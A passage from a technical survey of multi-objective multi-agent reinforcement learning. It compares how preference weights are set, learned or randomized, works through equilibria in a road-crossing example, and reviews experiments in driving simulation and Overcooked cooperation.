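The agents' preferences in MIRL do become different. In the runs on Line that Xia and Herrmann show, the agents of MIRL-S start near the operator's vector and then drift apart. On Spread, with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$ fixed at (0.35, 0.65), MIRL-D's weights vary between agents and from moment to moment. It is unclear whether these differences correspond to roles. Xia and Herrmann acknowledge that their tasks do not let them measure distinct roles independently, so they cannot relate a change in an agent's weights to a particular change in its behavior.

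### Whether an operator can steer the trained team

PCMA's main formulation does not let an operator set the trade-off. The team reward is a single number fixed before training, and the planners choose all the weights. A person could bypass the planners and give the actors other weights, but the actors trained mostly with the weights that the planners favored, and the published comparisons do not measure how a team would respond. The detailed algorithm in the paper's appendix includes a common preference vector, which the planners receive as input and which weights several team advantages. An operator could set this vector, but the main experiments do not vary it and judge the team by a single measure of success.

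The word "preference" therefore means something different in this view. In the first view, a weight of 0.8 on safety represents what the operator wants, and the Pareto front is a set of outcomes from which the operator picks one. In PCMA, the same weight means that the team did better when this agent leaned toward safety, whether or not anyone values safety that highly, so "role" would be a more accurate name. The returns that Wang and colleagues show spread along a front belong to different agents on the same team at the same time. They are parts of one solution, and an operator cannot choose among them.

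MIRL preserves the original meaning for the team, but its operator has to choose $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$ before training. Xia and Herrmann train a separate team for each of 21 values of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$, spaced 0.05 apart, and divide the budget of 5 million steps equally among them. The operator can then pick a stored team, but a task weight of 0.37 would need another training run. MIRL-D's controller does not remove this need, because it reacts to the agent's situation and never receives $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$.

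MO-MIX is the only method in that comparison that accepts the operator's vector as an input after training, and its hypervolume was 22 to 37% below MIRL-D's. Xia and Herrmann suggest that representing every trade-off in a single network may reduce performance somewhat. But MO-MIX also had to choose from a short list of discrete movements while the other methods moved freely, so the gap does not show how much performance is lost by making the weights adjustable.

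One could combine the two views by giving MIRL-D's controller $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$ as an extra input and sampling $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$ during training. The operator would set the overall trade-off, and the agents would learn how to divide it among themselves. Policy-gradient training would then have to cover every team preference at once, which might eliminate the small advantage of learned preferences over MO-COMA.

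## Third view: each agent has its own preferences, which others may not know

In the third view, each agent's preference vector describes the interests of the party it acts for. For example, two cars that meet at a crossing usually belong to different people. One passenger may want to arrive quickly while the other wants a smooth ride, and neither has agreed to work toward a common goal. No operator sets the whole preference profile, and no team score determines which agent should give way.

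When interests differ, one joint policy is rarely best for every agent, so researchers look for an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. For example, the two cars at 0.9 both go, and each gets a weighted return of 1.8. Tossing a coin to decide who goes would give each car 2.6 on average, but the car that lost the toss would do better by going anyway.

### The game that a preference profile defines

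Once all the weights are fixed and known, linear scalarization turns the problem into an ordinary game with one payoff number per agent. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, 2025) uses this reduction for games that last many steps, so that existing single-objective algorithms can solve them.

The weights matter because without them the theory excludes very little. A Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can improve one of its objectives without losing on another. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) credits Lloyd Shapley with the result that these are exactly the equilibria of the weighted games for different weight vectors. At the crossing, all four outcomes are Pareto-Nash equilibria, because a car that switches its action in any of them gains on one objective and loses on the other.

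The calculations for the crossing in this section are this reference's own. Let $p$ be a car's weight on progress, so that its weight on safety is $1-p$. The payoffs from the first section give the car these weighted returns:

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | $2p$ | $3+p$ |
| **Wait** | $4-3p$ | $4-4p$ |

Going is better than waiting only when $p$ is above 0.8 if the other car goes, or above 0.2 if the other car waits. The two cars' weights therefore determine the equilibria, because a car with $p$ below 0.2 always waits, a car with $p$ above 0.8 always goes, and a car in between does the opposite of the other.

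| | Car 2 below 0.2 | Car 2 between | Car 2 above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 below 0.2** | both wait | car 2 goes | car 2 goes |
| **Car 1 between** | car 1 goes | either car goes alone, or both randomize | car 2 goes |
| **Car 1 above 0.8** | car 1 goes | car 1 goes | both go |

A small change in one agent's weights can change the outcome for every agent. Suppose car 2 has a progress weight of 0.9. If car 1's progress weight is 0.79, car 1 waits and the total is (5, 7). If it is 0.81, both cars go and the total is (4, 0). Car 2's weighted return falls from 3.9 to 1.8, although its own preferences have not changed.

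In the middle cell, the weights do not determine which car goes, so the cars also need a convention, such as letting the car with the higher progress weight go. They can follow this convention only if each knows the other's weight.

Preferences may also become known only after an agent has gathered its experience. For this case, Lin designed an algorithm that explores without preference information and builds a model of the game. When it receives a preference profile, the algorithm scalarizes the model and solves it. Lin proves that, with high probability, the solution is approximately a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve all its objectives at once by changing only its own policy. At the crossing, this guarantee would rule out nothing, since it is even looser than the Pareto-Nash condition. The solution may still be better than guaranteed, because the algorithm computes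 it for the actual weights.

### Acting without knowing the other's weights

If the weights are private, car 1's best action depends on what it expects car 2 to want, what it thinks car 2 expects car 1 to want, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, removed this regress by starting the game with a lottery. The lottery draws each player's private information, called its type, from a probability distribution that all players know. Each player then sees only its own type. One of Harsanyi's examples is price competition between two companies that do not know each other's costs.

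In such a game, a strategy is a rule that gives an action for every type the player might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type's action is the best on average over the other players' possible types.

At the crossing, a car's type is its progress weight. Suppose the lottery draws both weights independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the other car goes with probability $q$, the expected advantage of going over waiting is
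$$\big[2pq + (3+p)(1-q)\big] - \big[(4-3p)q + (4-4p)(1-q)\big] = 5p - 1 - 3q.$$
So a car should go when $p > 0.2 + 0.6q$. Whatever rule the other car uses, the best reply is to go above some threshold $t$. If both cars use the same threshold, then $q = 1-t$, which gives
$$t = 0.2 + 0.6(1-t), \qquad t = 0.5.$$

"Go if your progress weight exceeds 0.5" is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A car at 0.6 expects 2.4 from going and 1.9 from waiting, while a car at 0.4 expects 2.1 from going and 2.6 from waiting. The equilibrium is unique, except that a car at exactly 0.5 can do either. The cars could find it by repeatedly switching to the best reply. If they start with a threshold of 0.2, the next thresholds are 0.68, 0.39, 0.56 and so on, each 40% closer to 0.5 than the last.

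The table compares this result with what happens when the weights are visible. In the second row, two cars with middle weights randomize, each going with the probability that leaves the other indifferent. In the third row, they follow the convention that the more eager car goes.

| What the cars know | Exactly one goes | Both go | Both wait | Average weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights only | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.88 |
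| Both weights, no convention | 74% | 13% | 13% | 2.98 |
| Both weights, the more eager car goes | 92% | 4% | 4% | 3.30 |

Visible weights help, but most of the gain in return comes from the convention. Without it, two cars with middle weights still get in each other's way half the time. The remaining failures in the last row happen when both weights are above 0.8 or both below 0.2, and no information can prevent them.

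### A disputed theorem

Li and colleagues, who developed the method AA-MAMORL, base it on the claim that agents cannot reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium without access to everyone's preferences or a structured model of them. They support this claim with three theorems:

- **Theorem 1:** If agents know only that the others' preference vectors are independent and uniformly distributed, the concept of Bayesian Nash equilibrium is "inapplicable".
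- **Theorem 2:** If agents can observe one another's preferences before acting, an equilibrium exists.
- **Theorem 3:** If each agent's preferences are a continuous function of its own private observation, an equilibrium exists.

The crossing is a counterexample to Theorem 1. Its weights are private, independent and uniform, and the rule with threshold 0.5 is an equilibrium.

The error is in the proof's treatment of averages. Its first step is correct, since the others' weights are unrelated to anything agent $i$ knows and agent $i$'s belief about them therefore stays uniform. The others' strategies are also not "measurable" with respect to agent $i$'s own type, so agent $i$ cannot work out their actions from its own information. From this, the proof concludes that agent $i$'s expected utility does not exist.

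Agent $i$ can average over the other agents' types without knowing them. The average only needs each of their strategies to be a measurable function of that agent's own type, which Li and colleagues' definition of a strategy already requires. If agent $i$ could deduce the others' actions from its own type, it would have nothing to average over.

The same argument would also invalidate the other two theorems. The proof of Theorem 2 averages over other agents' observations, which agent $i$ cannot see either. Theorem 3 directly contradicts Theorem 1. Suppose each agent's private observation is a preference vector drawn independently and uniformly, and the agent uses that vector as its weights. The weights are then a continuous function of a private observation, so Theorem 3 implies that an equilibrium exists. They are also independent, uniform and hidden, so Theorem 1 implies that the concept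 does not apply.

*Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Weber, 1985) proved that an equilibrium exists under general conditions, which *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2021) restates. The payoffs must be continuous, and the players' types must not depend on one another too strongly, meaning that any event that would have probability zero if the types were independent must also have probability zero under their true distribution.

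Private preferences of the kind in Theorem 1 meet these conditions. Independent types satisfy the condition on information. A finite set of actions satisfies the condition on payoffs, as *Constrained School Choice with Incomplete Information* (2021) notes when it applies the theorem to school admissions. According to He and colleagues, there are also equilibria in which nobody randomizes if actions are finite, types are independent and no player's payoff depends directly on another's type. This assumes that no single type has positive probability, as with uniform weights. The crossing fits this case because another agent's weights affect a car's payoff only through that agent's actions.

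The result also covers games longer than one move. If the numbers of steps, actions and possible observations are finite, each agent has a finite number of complete plans, and choosing one counts as a single move. A learning algorithm may still fail to find the equilibrium. The argument also requires preferences to be weighted sums, because an equilibrium may not exist with non-linear utility functions.

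Theorems 2 and 3 may need an extra condition on information, which does not appear in their proofs. Two drones that both observe a target's exact position violate this condition because their observations are strongly dependent. He et al. cite games with finitely many actions that have no equilibrium when the condition fails.

A weaker version of Li and colleagues' claim still holds. Agents that know one another's preferences can often coordinate better, as the crossing shows, and may learn more easily. Li and colleagues' algorithms can therefore be useful even though Theorem 1 is false.

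### AA-MAMORL: shared information in training only

Li and colleagues built two systems. In the first, which they call the global-preference method (GP), every actor receives its own observation and the complete preference profile. Each agent's critic predicts that agent's return vector $\mathbf{Q}_i$ from the state, all actions and the profile. Training adjusts the actor to increase $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{Q}_i$, the agent's weighted return.

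GP also uses generalized policy improvement, but it generates its 32 candidate actions by varying only the agent's own preference vector and holding the other agents' vectors fixed. This restriction suits agents with separate interests.

GP agents have to communicate their preferences while acting, which may be impossible in places such as a disaster zone. The second system, AA-MAMORL, removes this need by assuming that an agent's preferences follow from its observation, $\mathbf{w}_i = g_i(o_i)$. In Li and colleagues' example, a rail traveler in a hurry cares most about arriving on time, while one booking well in advance cares more about price. The actor therefore needs only $o_i$ as input.

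Information about the other agents enters through the critic, which uses attention to estimate how much each agent matters to each other agent:

1. An embedding layer for each agent turns its observation, action and preference vector into a list of 128 numbers.
2. From these lists, the attention layer computes a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$ for every agent.
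3. The layer compares agent $i$'s query with every agent's key. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$:
$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_l/\sqrt{d}\big)},$$
where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors.
4. The layer adds up the values as $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$. Eight such calculations run in parallel, with different learned parameters.
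5. After further processing, an output layer for agent $i$ turns the combined result into the return vector $\mathbf{Q}_i$.

If car 2's preferences strongly affect car 1's returns, training can raise $\alpha_{12}$. A trained agent acts without the critic, so it does not use the other agents' preferences. Its actor has learned to respond to the range of behavior it encountered in training. At the crossing, a successful actor would learn to go when its own weight is above 0.5, which is the equilibrium with private weights.

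The assumption about preferences is restrictive because, once $g_i$ is fixed, the weighted reward $g_i(o_i)\cdot\mathbf{r}_i$ depends only on the state and the agents' actions, like an ordinary reward. The problem is then a single-objective game, even though the critic keeps the objectives separate. A rail traveler who came to care less about saving money could not give the agent new weights, because the actor has no separate input for them. The traveler would have to change what the agent observes or retrain it.

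### Results in nine environments

Li and colleagues tested both systems in five particle-world tasks and four tasks from MOMAland. Each particle-world task adds low energy use to the original goal. In three of them, some agents have opposed goals. In Tag, for instance, slower agents chase a faster one. In the MOMAland task Mountain Walker, robots carry a package quickly but steadily. In Surround, Escort and Catch, drones stay close to a target but apart from one another.

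Each agent's preferences were a fixed linear function of its observation, and all methods used the same functions. One baseline, individual preference (IP), gives each agent only its own observation and weights. The others are MADDPG with weighted rewards, MO-MIX, and GPI-PD, a single-agent method that Li and colleagues adapted. The score, global utility, is the average of the agents' weighted returns. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten training runs.

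| Task | AA-MAMORL | GP | IP | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 528.1 (26.7) | 255.9 (91.4) | 161.0 (2.4) | 397.8 (2.7), MADDPG |
| Escort | 613.8 (90.8) | 569.9 (0.6) | 290.0 (3.4) | 316.0 (7.4), MADDPG |
| Mountain Walker | −25.8 (6.8) | −31.4 (21.1) | −102.4 (0.0) | −99.3 (0.4), MO-MIX |
| Surround | 615.7 (58.9) | 436.1 (1.2) | 225.7 (33.8) | 405.4 (0.3), MADDPG |
| Adversary | −26.9 (2.4) | −64.5 (6.2) | −160.8 (34.3) | −61.2 (11.7), MO-MIX |
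| Push | −21.1 (1.9) | −40.6 (15.7) | −216.6 (54.2) | −44.3 (33.5), MO-MIX |
| Reference | −51.1 (2.2) | −67.7 (9.7) | −109.1 (15.1) | −66.9 (22.8), MO-MIX |
| Spread | −53.8 (0.6) | −128.3 (38.7) | −130.7 (25.9) | −73.8 (1.2), GPI-PD |
| Tag | −15.0 (1.5) | −57.8 (15.4) | −145.2 (33.7) | −31.7 (7.0), MO-MIX |

AA-MAMORL has the highest average in every task, often by a wide margin, but not always the highest hypervolume. GPI-PD has a higher hypervolume in Escort (385 against 185) and Catch (252 against 216), though the Catch difference is within the variation between runs. GP and MO-MIX have slightly higher hypervolumes than AA-MAMORL in Reference.

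GP beats IP on average in every task, which suggests that access to the profile helps. But it trails at least one of the other baselines in five of the nine tasks, and in Catch it scores well below MADDPG and GPI-PD, neither of which is designed to share preferences. Li and colleagues attribute the Catch result to a lack of consensus between agents with conflicting preferences. Since AA-MAMORL gives its actors less information than GP and still does better, the attention critic may account for much of its success. The comparison lacks a version with both the attention critic and visible preferences, which would help test this.

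Li and colleagues also interpret IP's poor scores as support for Theorem 1. The experiment cannot support it, because the preferences are functions of observations and not independent random draws. When acting, IP agents also have the same information as AA-MAMORL agents, since an agent can calculate its own weights from its observation. The gap between the two must therefore come from training, and AA-MAMORL's scores show that agents can do well without seeing anyone else's weights.

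The preferences are not very private in some of these tasks either. Each drone in Surround observes its own position, its teammates' positions and the target's, which is nearly all the information that determines its teammates' weights. Its network could learn the rest during training. In such a task, giving GP the profile adds inputs but little new information.

Finally, a high average utility does not show that the agents are close to an equilibrium. The two cars at 0.9 have a higher average utility when one of them waits, although that outcome is unstable. In Tag, a catch rewards the pursuers and penalizes the agent they catch, so the average may not show which agents gained. Li and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would freeze all agents but one, retrain that agent, and measure how much it gains.

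### Learning what another agent wants

A developer who trains all the agents can train a central critic on everyone's preferences. If rival companies build the cars, each agent may have to infer the others' preferences from their behavior. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that another agent's utility function would be a good and possibly sufficient predictor of its actions. They list how to estimate such functions from behavior as an open question.

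The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes a general approach called utility reconstruction. The observer assumes that the other agent maximizes some unknown utility function and looks for functions that fit its past actions. It then predicts the next action by maximizing the estimated function from the other agent's point of view. Because the method assumes rationality, an agent that is still exploring or has learned badly could mislead the observer. If utility is linear, the observer only has to estimate the other agent's weights.

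At the crossing, even one observation helps the cars coordinate. Suppose the cars play the equilibrium with private weights and then meet again with the same weights. If car 1 went and car 2 waited, both know that car 1's weight is above 0.5 and car 2's is below it. The only equilibrium of the second meeting is for each to repeat its action, so exactly one car goes. If both went, both weights are above 0.5, and the threshold in the symmetric equilibrium rises to about 0.64. If both waited, it falls to about 0.36. In either of these last two cases, exactly one car goes about 40% of the time. Overall, exactly one car goes in 70% of second meetings, compared with 50% of first meetings. This assumes that no car goes the first time just to appear more eager than it is.

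Most early work on multi-objective games modeled opponents' actions instead of their preferences. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020) describes initial work that predicted opponents' behavior from how often they had taken each action. It leaves modeling their utility functions directly to future research and suggests using Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating unknown functions. Action frequencies can predict an opponent's behavior in familiar situations, and an estimate of its preference weights could extend those predictions to new ones.

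Agents could also communicate, but this is not always in their interest, especially in competitive settings, as *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) points out. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and Nowé, 2021) studies four communication protocols inspired by Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds.

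A binding commitment would help both cars at the crossing, even if they kept their weights secret. Suppose car 1 commits first, knowing only that car 2's weight is uniformly distributed. It should commit to going if its own weight is above about 0.36, and to waiting otherwise. If car 1 commits to going, car 2 goes too only if its weight is above 0.8. If car 1 commits to waiting, car 2 goes unless its weight is below 0.2. Exactly one car therefore goes 80% of the time. The average return rises from 2.88 without communication to 3.29 for car 1 and 2.96 for car 2, so the car that commits first gains more.

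Ropke and colleagues compared their protocols with agents that did not communicate, using five two-player games. When agents had to learn when to communicate, communication emerged among both self-interested and cooperative agents. Communication did not always make behavior more stable. In some cases the agents learned cyclic policies, in which they rotated through several strategies. Researchers had not previously seen such policies in these games.

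## Fourth view: random preferences that train one policy for a varied population

A car that trains only among cautious cars learns to expect the others to wait. If every other car at the crossing has a progress weight of 0.1, going is the best action for any car whose own weight is above 0.2. When a car trained this way later meets one with a weight of 0.9, both go. More training in the same traffic would not help, because the car would never meet others with different priorities.

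In the fourth view, the designer supplies such drivers by giving every agent random preference weights, which vary the population in which the policy learns. These weights don't represent the preferences of any operator or passenger, and unlike the weights from PCMA's Dirichlet planners, they don't have to help a team. Training usually uses self-play, in which copies of the learning policy control all the agents, so the traffic improves along with the policy. After training, the designer chooses the deployed agent's preference weights.

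### One network, many drivers

The largest demonstration comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to train a single network that controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, with up to 150 of them on one map. Training works as follows:

1. Each agent $n$ draws a weight for each objective $k$. *TerraTransfer* (2026), a later driving system that adopts the scheme, writes the draw as $w_k^{(n)} \sim \mathcal{U}(w_k^{\min}, w_k^{\max})$, a uniform distribution between two limits, and repeats it for every episode.
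2. The agent's reward is the weighted sum of its objectives, which include reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying traffic lights.
3. The network receives the agent's own weights, along with the positions and speeds of nearby agents. It does not receive the other agents' weights or goals.
4. The network chooses an action for every agent, and PPO updates it with the experience of all of them.

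These weights need not sum to 1, but dividing them by their sum gives a preference vector with the same best actions. The scheme also lets a PPO episode with 150 agents train the policy on up to 150 preferences instead of one.

In Gigaflow, random preferences make some drivers cautious, while others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. An agent cannot tell in advance which kind of driver is approaching, so it has to judge by how the other car moves and allow for unexpected behavior.

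Later systems have kept and extended this idea. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) still draws weights for each agent and episode. *CounterPlay* (2026) also uses the weights after training. It rewinds the simulation to a moment before a failure and replays it with one car's weights set to each of five styles, from cautious to aggressive, to find one that avoids the failure. The other cars keep their own weights and react to the first car. *SHRED* (2026) adds variety beyond the weights by giving vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different dynamics, rewards and ways of generating goals.

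### What a shared network converges to

Agents that share a network still have separate interests. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this kind of training when each agent draws a type at the start of an episode and the network receives that type as an input. Let $V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be agent $i$'s expected return when it uses policy $\pi_1$ and all the others use $\pi_2$. The average over the $n$ agents is
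$$\hat{V}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$
The paper proves that the ordinary update of a shared network follows, on average, the gradient of $\hat{V}$ with respect to $\pi_1$ only, evaluated with both policies set to the current one. In effect, training picks an agent at random, improves its return while the others stay as they are, and then gives everyone the new policy. The update does not account for harm to the other agents' returns, so two cars at 0.9 that share a network will still both go.

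A shared equilibrium is a policy $\pi^*$ for which no alternative $\pi$ satisfies $\hat{V}(\pi, \pi^*) > \hat{V}(\pi^*, \pi^*)$. Vadori and colleagues compare this to a chess contest in which each player submits one program before a coin toss decides who plays white, so the program has to be good with either color.

If all agents draw their types independently from the same distribution, a shared equilibrium is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which every agent follows the same rule. The policy can set each type's behavior separately, so it maximizes the average only if almost every type is acting optimally. In the crossing with uniform weights, an agent goes if its progress weight exceeds 0.5, as found earlier. When agents draw from different distributions, a shared equilibrium may not be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because two agents of the same type may face different competitors,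 and a network that receives only the type has to treat them alike.

Agents with equal weights and observations also have equal action probabilities. If two cars at 0.5 see the same thing, a shared network cannot make the first go and the second wait. It can only have both randomize, and then exactly one of them goes only half the time. Random weights give almost every car a definite best action, but under the 0.5 rule exactly one car still goes only half the time. A difference in what the cars see helps more. If one car has the other on its right, the network can learn to give way to the right.

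Vadori and colleagues prove that self-play reaches an approximate shared equilibrium in a finite number of steps, provided that each step brings a minimum gain and the game is "extended transitive". A game is extended transitive if there is a bounded measure of skill that is higher for a new policy than for the current one whenever the new policy does better against the current population. By this reference's own calculations, the crossing has no such measure. If everyone goes, a car that waits gains 1.5 on average over its possible weights, so waiting would have to be the more skilled policy. If everyone waits, a car that goes also gains 1.5 on average, so going would have to be the more skilled policy, which contradicts the first case.

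The same contradiction arises in any game where the best action is to do what the others are not doing, which is common in traffic. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for such games, but they can still have shared equilibria that training can find, as at the crossing.

### Independent, correlated and learned preferences

The designer also has to choose the distribution of the weights. Independent draws are the simplest and cover a wide range of individual drivers, but they rarely produce a population in which nearly all drivers have similar preferences. If progress weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, ten cars will all have a weight above 0.8 about once in ten million episodes. Real preferences can be correlated, for example at rush hour, when nearly everyone is in a hurry.

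The table shows how much the correlation between the two cars' weights matters at the crossing. In all three rows, each car's weight is uniform between 0 and 1, and each car sees only its own weight. The cars know the joint distribution, so in the last two rows each can work out the other's weight.

| How the two weights are related | Exactly one goes | Both go | Both wait | Average weighted return |
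|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.88 |
| Opposite (0.7 meets 0.3) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.50 |
| Identical (0.7 meets 0.7) | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.46 |

The second row uses the equilibrium in which the more eager car goes. In the third row, a shared network has to treat the cars alike, so cars with middle weights randomize. A test on independent weights would not show that the second case is easy or that the third is hard.

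A designer can also learn the distribution of preferences. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, did this for simulated traffic using social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how people trade their own outcomes against those of others. An angle $\phi$ combines the vehicle's own reward $r_i$ with $r_i^N$, the average reward of the vehicles within 10 meters:
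$$r_i^C = \cos(\phi)\, r_i + \sin(\phi)\, r_i^N.$$
At 0° the vehicle is selfish, at 90° it maximizes only its neighbors' average reward, and at −90° it minimizes that average. An angle of 30° corresponds to weights of about 0.63 and 0.37 when they are scaled to sum to 1. Negative angles fall outside the usual definition of a preference vector because they make the neighbors' weight negative.

In a first experiment, each vehicle drew its angle uniformly between 0° and 90° and received it as an input. Peng and colleagues then tested the trained policy with the same angle for every vehicle. The share of vehicles that reached their destination was highest at an intermediate angle, so some concern for neighbors helped the whole population.

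The full method, CoPO, draws the angles from a normal distribution and uses a meta-gradient, as MIRL does, to shift the mean and spread toward values that raise the average reward of all vehicles. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight runs.

| What the vehicles maximize | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (independent PPO) | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
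| Neighbors' reward | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| Mix, fixed distribution around 0° | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
| Mix, learned distribution (CoPO) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

CoPO performs best in every environment, with the clearest lead over independent PPO at the intersection, where vehicles must work out which goes first. But its success is weak evidence that variety helps. During training, the mean angle rose and the spread of angles shrank, so the vehicles gave more weight to their neighbors' rewards and became more alike.

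There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the spread had much effect. The description of CoPO's final algorithm lists only the local observation as the policy's input. If the policy does not receive $\phi$, it cannot adapt its behavior to the angle, and its updates average over the random draws. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in radians, the average of $\cos\phi$ is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos\mu$ and the average of $\sin\phi$ is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\sin\mu$. Both are the values at $\mu$ multiplied by the same factor. Until PPO's clipping takes effect, the average update is therefore slightly smaller than, but otherwise the same as, the update when everyone has the angle $\mu$.

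Vadori and colleagues learn a distribution for a different purpose, to make a simulated market match given statistics. Between 5 and 10 merchants trade with 500 customers. A merchant's reward is its profit minus a penalty $\xi|q|$, where $q$ is its stock of goods and $\xi$ is a random weight that represents its dislike of holding stock. The merchants also differ in which customers they can reach. One merchant draws its type from one distribution and the rest draw theirs from another, with 23 adjustable parameters in all.

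To match the statistics, the paper's method, CALSHEQ, adds a second learning agent, the calibrator, which adjusts the parameters while the merchants learn. Training the merchants to equilibrium and measuring the error for each new choice of parameters would be very slow. The calibrator's reward is higher the closer the market comes to its targets, such as a 25% market share for the first merchant. The calibrator is designed to learn more slowly than the merchants, so that they can approach an equilibrium before the distribution changes much.

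CALSHEQ came closer to the targets than Bayesian optimization, a standard search method that tried new parameters every 100 training rounds. Bayesian optimization sometimes changed the parameters too much at once for the merchants to adapt. In one experiment, the first merchant ended up losing money, although it could have broken even by doing nothing.

### Meeting a different population

A shared policy is a good response to the population it trained in, so it can fail in another population even if it has trained with every weight found there. Suppose cars that trained with uniform weights between 0 and 1 move to a town where all weights lie between 0.5 and 1. They learned to go when their weight is above 0.5, so in the town every car goes every time, and the average weighted return is 1.50. Retraining in the town would raise the threshold to about 0.64 and the return to 2.21. The old threshold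 does worse because it was learned when other cars went less often.

Peng and colleagues tested a more drastic change by replacing some of the learned vehicles with ones that follow fixed rules for cruising, changing lanes and emergency stops. The table shows success rates in percent before the change and with 75% rule-based vehicles.

| Environment | Independent PPO, none | Independent PPO, 75% | CoPO, none | CoPO, 75% |
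|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 50.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 40.2 | 86.1 | 84.7 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 64.9 | 79.7 | 70.0 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 49.7 | 65.0 | 38.5 |

Independent PPO got worse in every environment. At the tollgate, replacing only a quarter of the vehicles cut its success rate to 43.6%. CoPO held up well in three environments, but its performance fell more than independent PPO's in the parking lot. Peng and colleagues attribute CoPO's robustness to its distribution of angles. The comparison cannot show this, because CoPO also trains its vehicles on their neighbors' rewards and independent PPO does not. A fairer test would compare CoPO with a population that has the same mean angle but no spread.

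More training alone does not remove the problem. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, planners with fixed reward weights trained by self-play for $10^{11}$ agent steps, but their at-fault collision rates still differed between traffic made up of their own copies and rule-based traffic. The gap was larger with a detailed reward, which included comfort and lane alignment, than with a simple one. The paper describes random reward weights as a compelling remedy, but notes that the designer must then search for a good distribution of weights instead of a good reward.

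### Partners with tastes of their own

The same argument applies to agents that cooperate with people. In Overcooked, a video game that researchers use to study teamwork, two cooks prepare soups together and share one score. Agents trained by self-play tend to settle on one way of working and cope badly with a partner who works differently. An established remedy is to train a pool of varied partners, then train the final agent with all of them. However, every partner in the pool still tries to maximize the game's score, which people may not do.

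Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe a kitchen where tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is the efficient choice, so all partners in an ordinary pool make it. If a person starts a tomato soup instead, the agent adds onions and ruins it.

Hidden-utility self-play fills half the training pool with partners whose rewards differ from the game score. Each has a hidden reward $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}$, where $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ records game events such as picking up an onion and $\mathbf{w}$ is a random list of weights. The partner trains to maximize this reward alongside a teammate that maximizes the score. A filter then drops partners whose events are too similar to those of other partners. The final agent trains to maximize the score with each of the 36 partners in the resulting pool.

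Yu and colleagues train a separate partner network for each random preference, whereas Gigaflow uses one network for all of them. Their final agent also has no preference input, so it has to infer its partner's preference from the partner's actions. They describe the amount of computation needed for the pool of partners as a major limitation. A single conditioned network for the partners might reduce that computation.

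They tested the agent with ten scripted partners that were not in the pool. It scored more than 5 points above the best of three earlier methods in seven pairings, and within 5 points of it in the other three. By far the largest difference was in the kitchen with distant tomatoes. With a partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new agent scored 278 and the earlier ones scored between 16 and 23. The improvement was small with models that imitate recorded human players, which were tested in kitchens that had only onions, where partners can differ in fewer ways.

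Sixty volunteers, split into five groups with one kitchen each, also played with the agents. After a period of free play, they ranked the new agent as more helpful than the other three. When they then played for points in a kitchen with several kinds of order, they averaged 383 with the new agent and 317 to 324 with the others. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the new agent was the only one that correctly added tomatoes to a half-filled tomato pot. This flexibility barely lowered its score with people who preferred onions, which was 340, compared with 325 to 344 for the others.

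This is the most direct evidence that random preferences help an agent work with people. But the benefit depends on which events the designer lists. If $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ had no entry for tomatoes, no $\mathbf{w}$ could have directly expressed a preference for them.

### Robust driving and human driving

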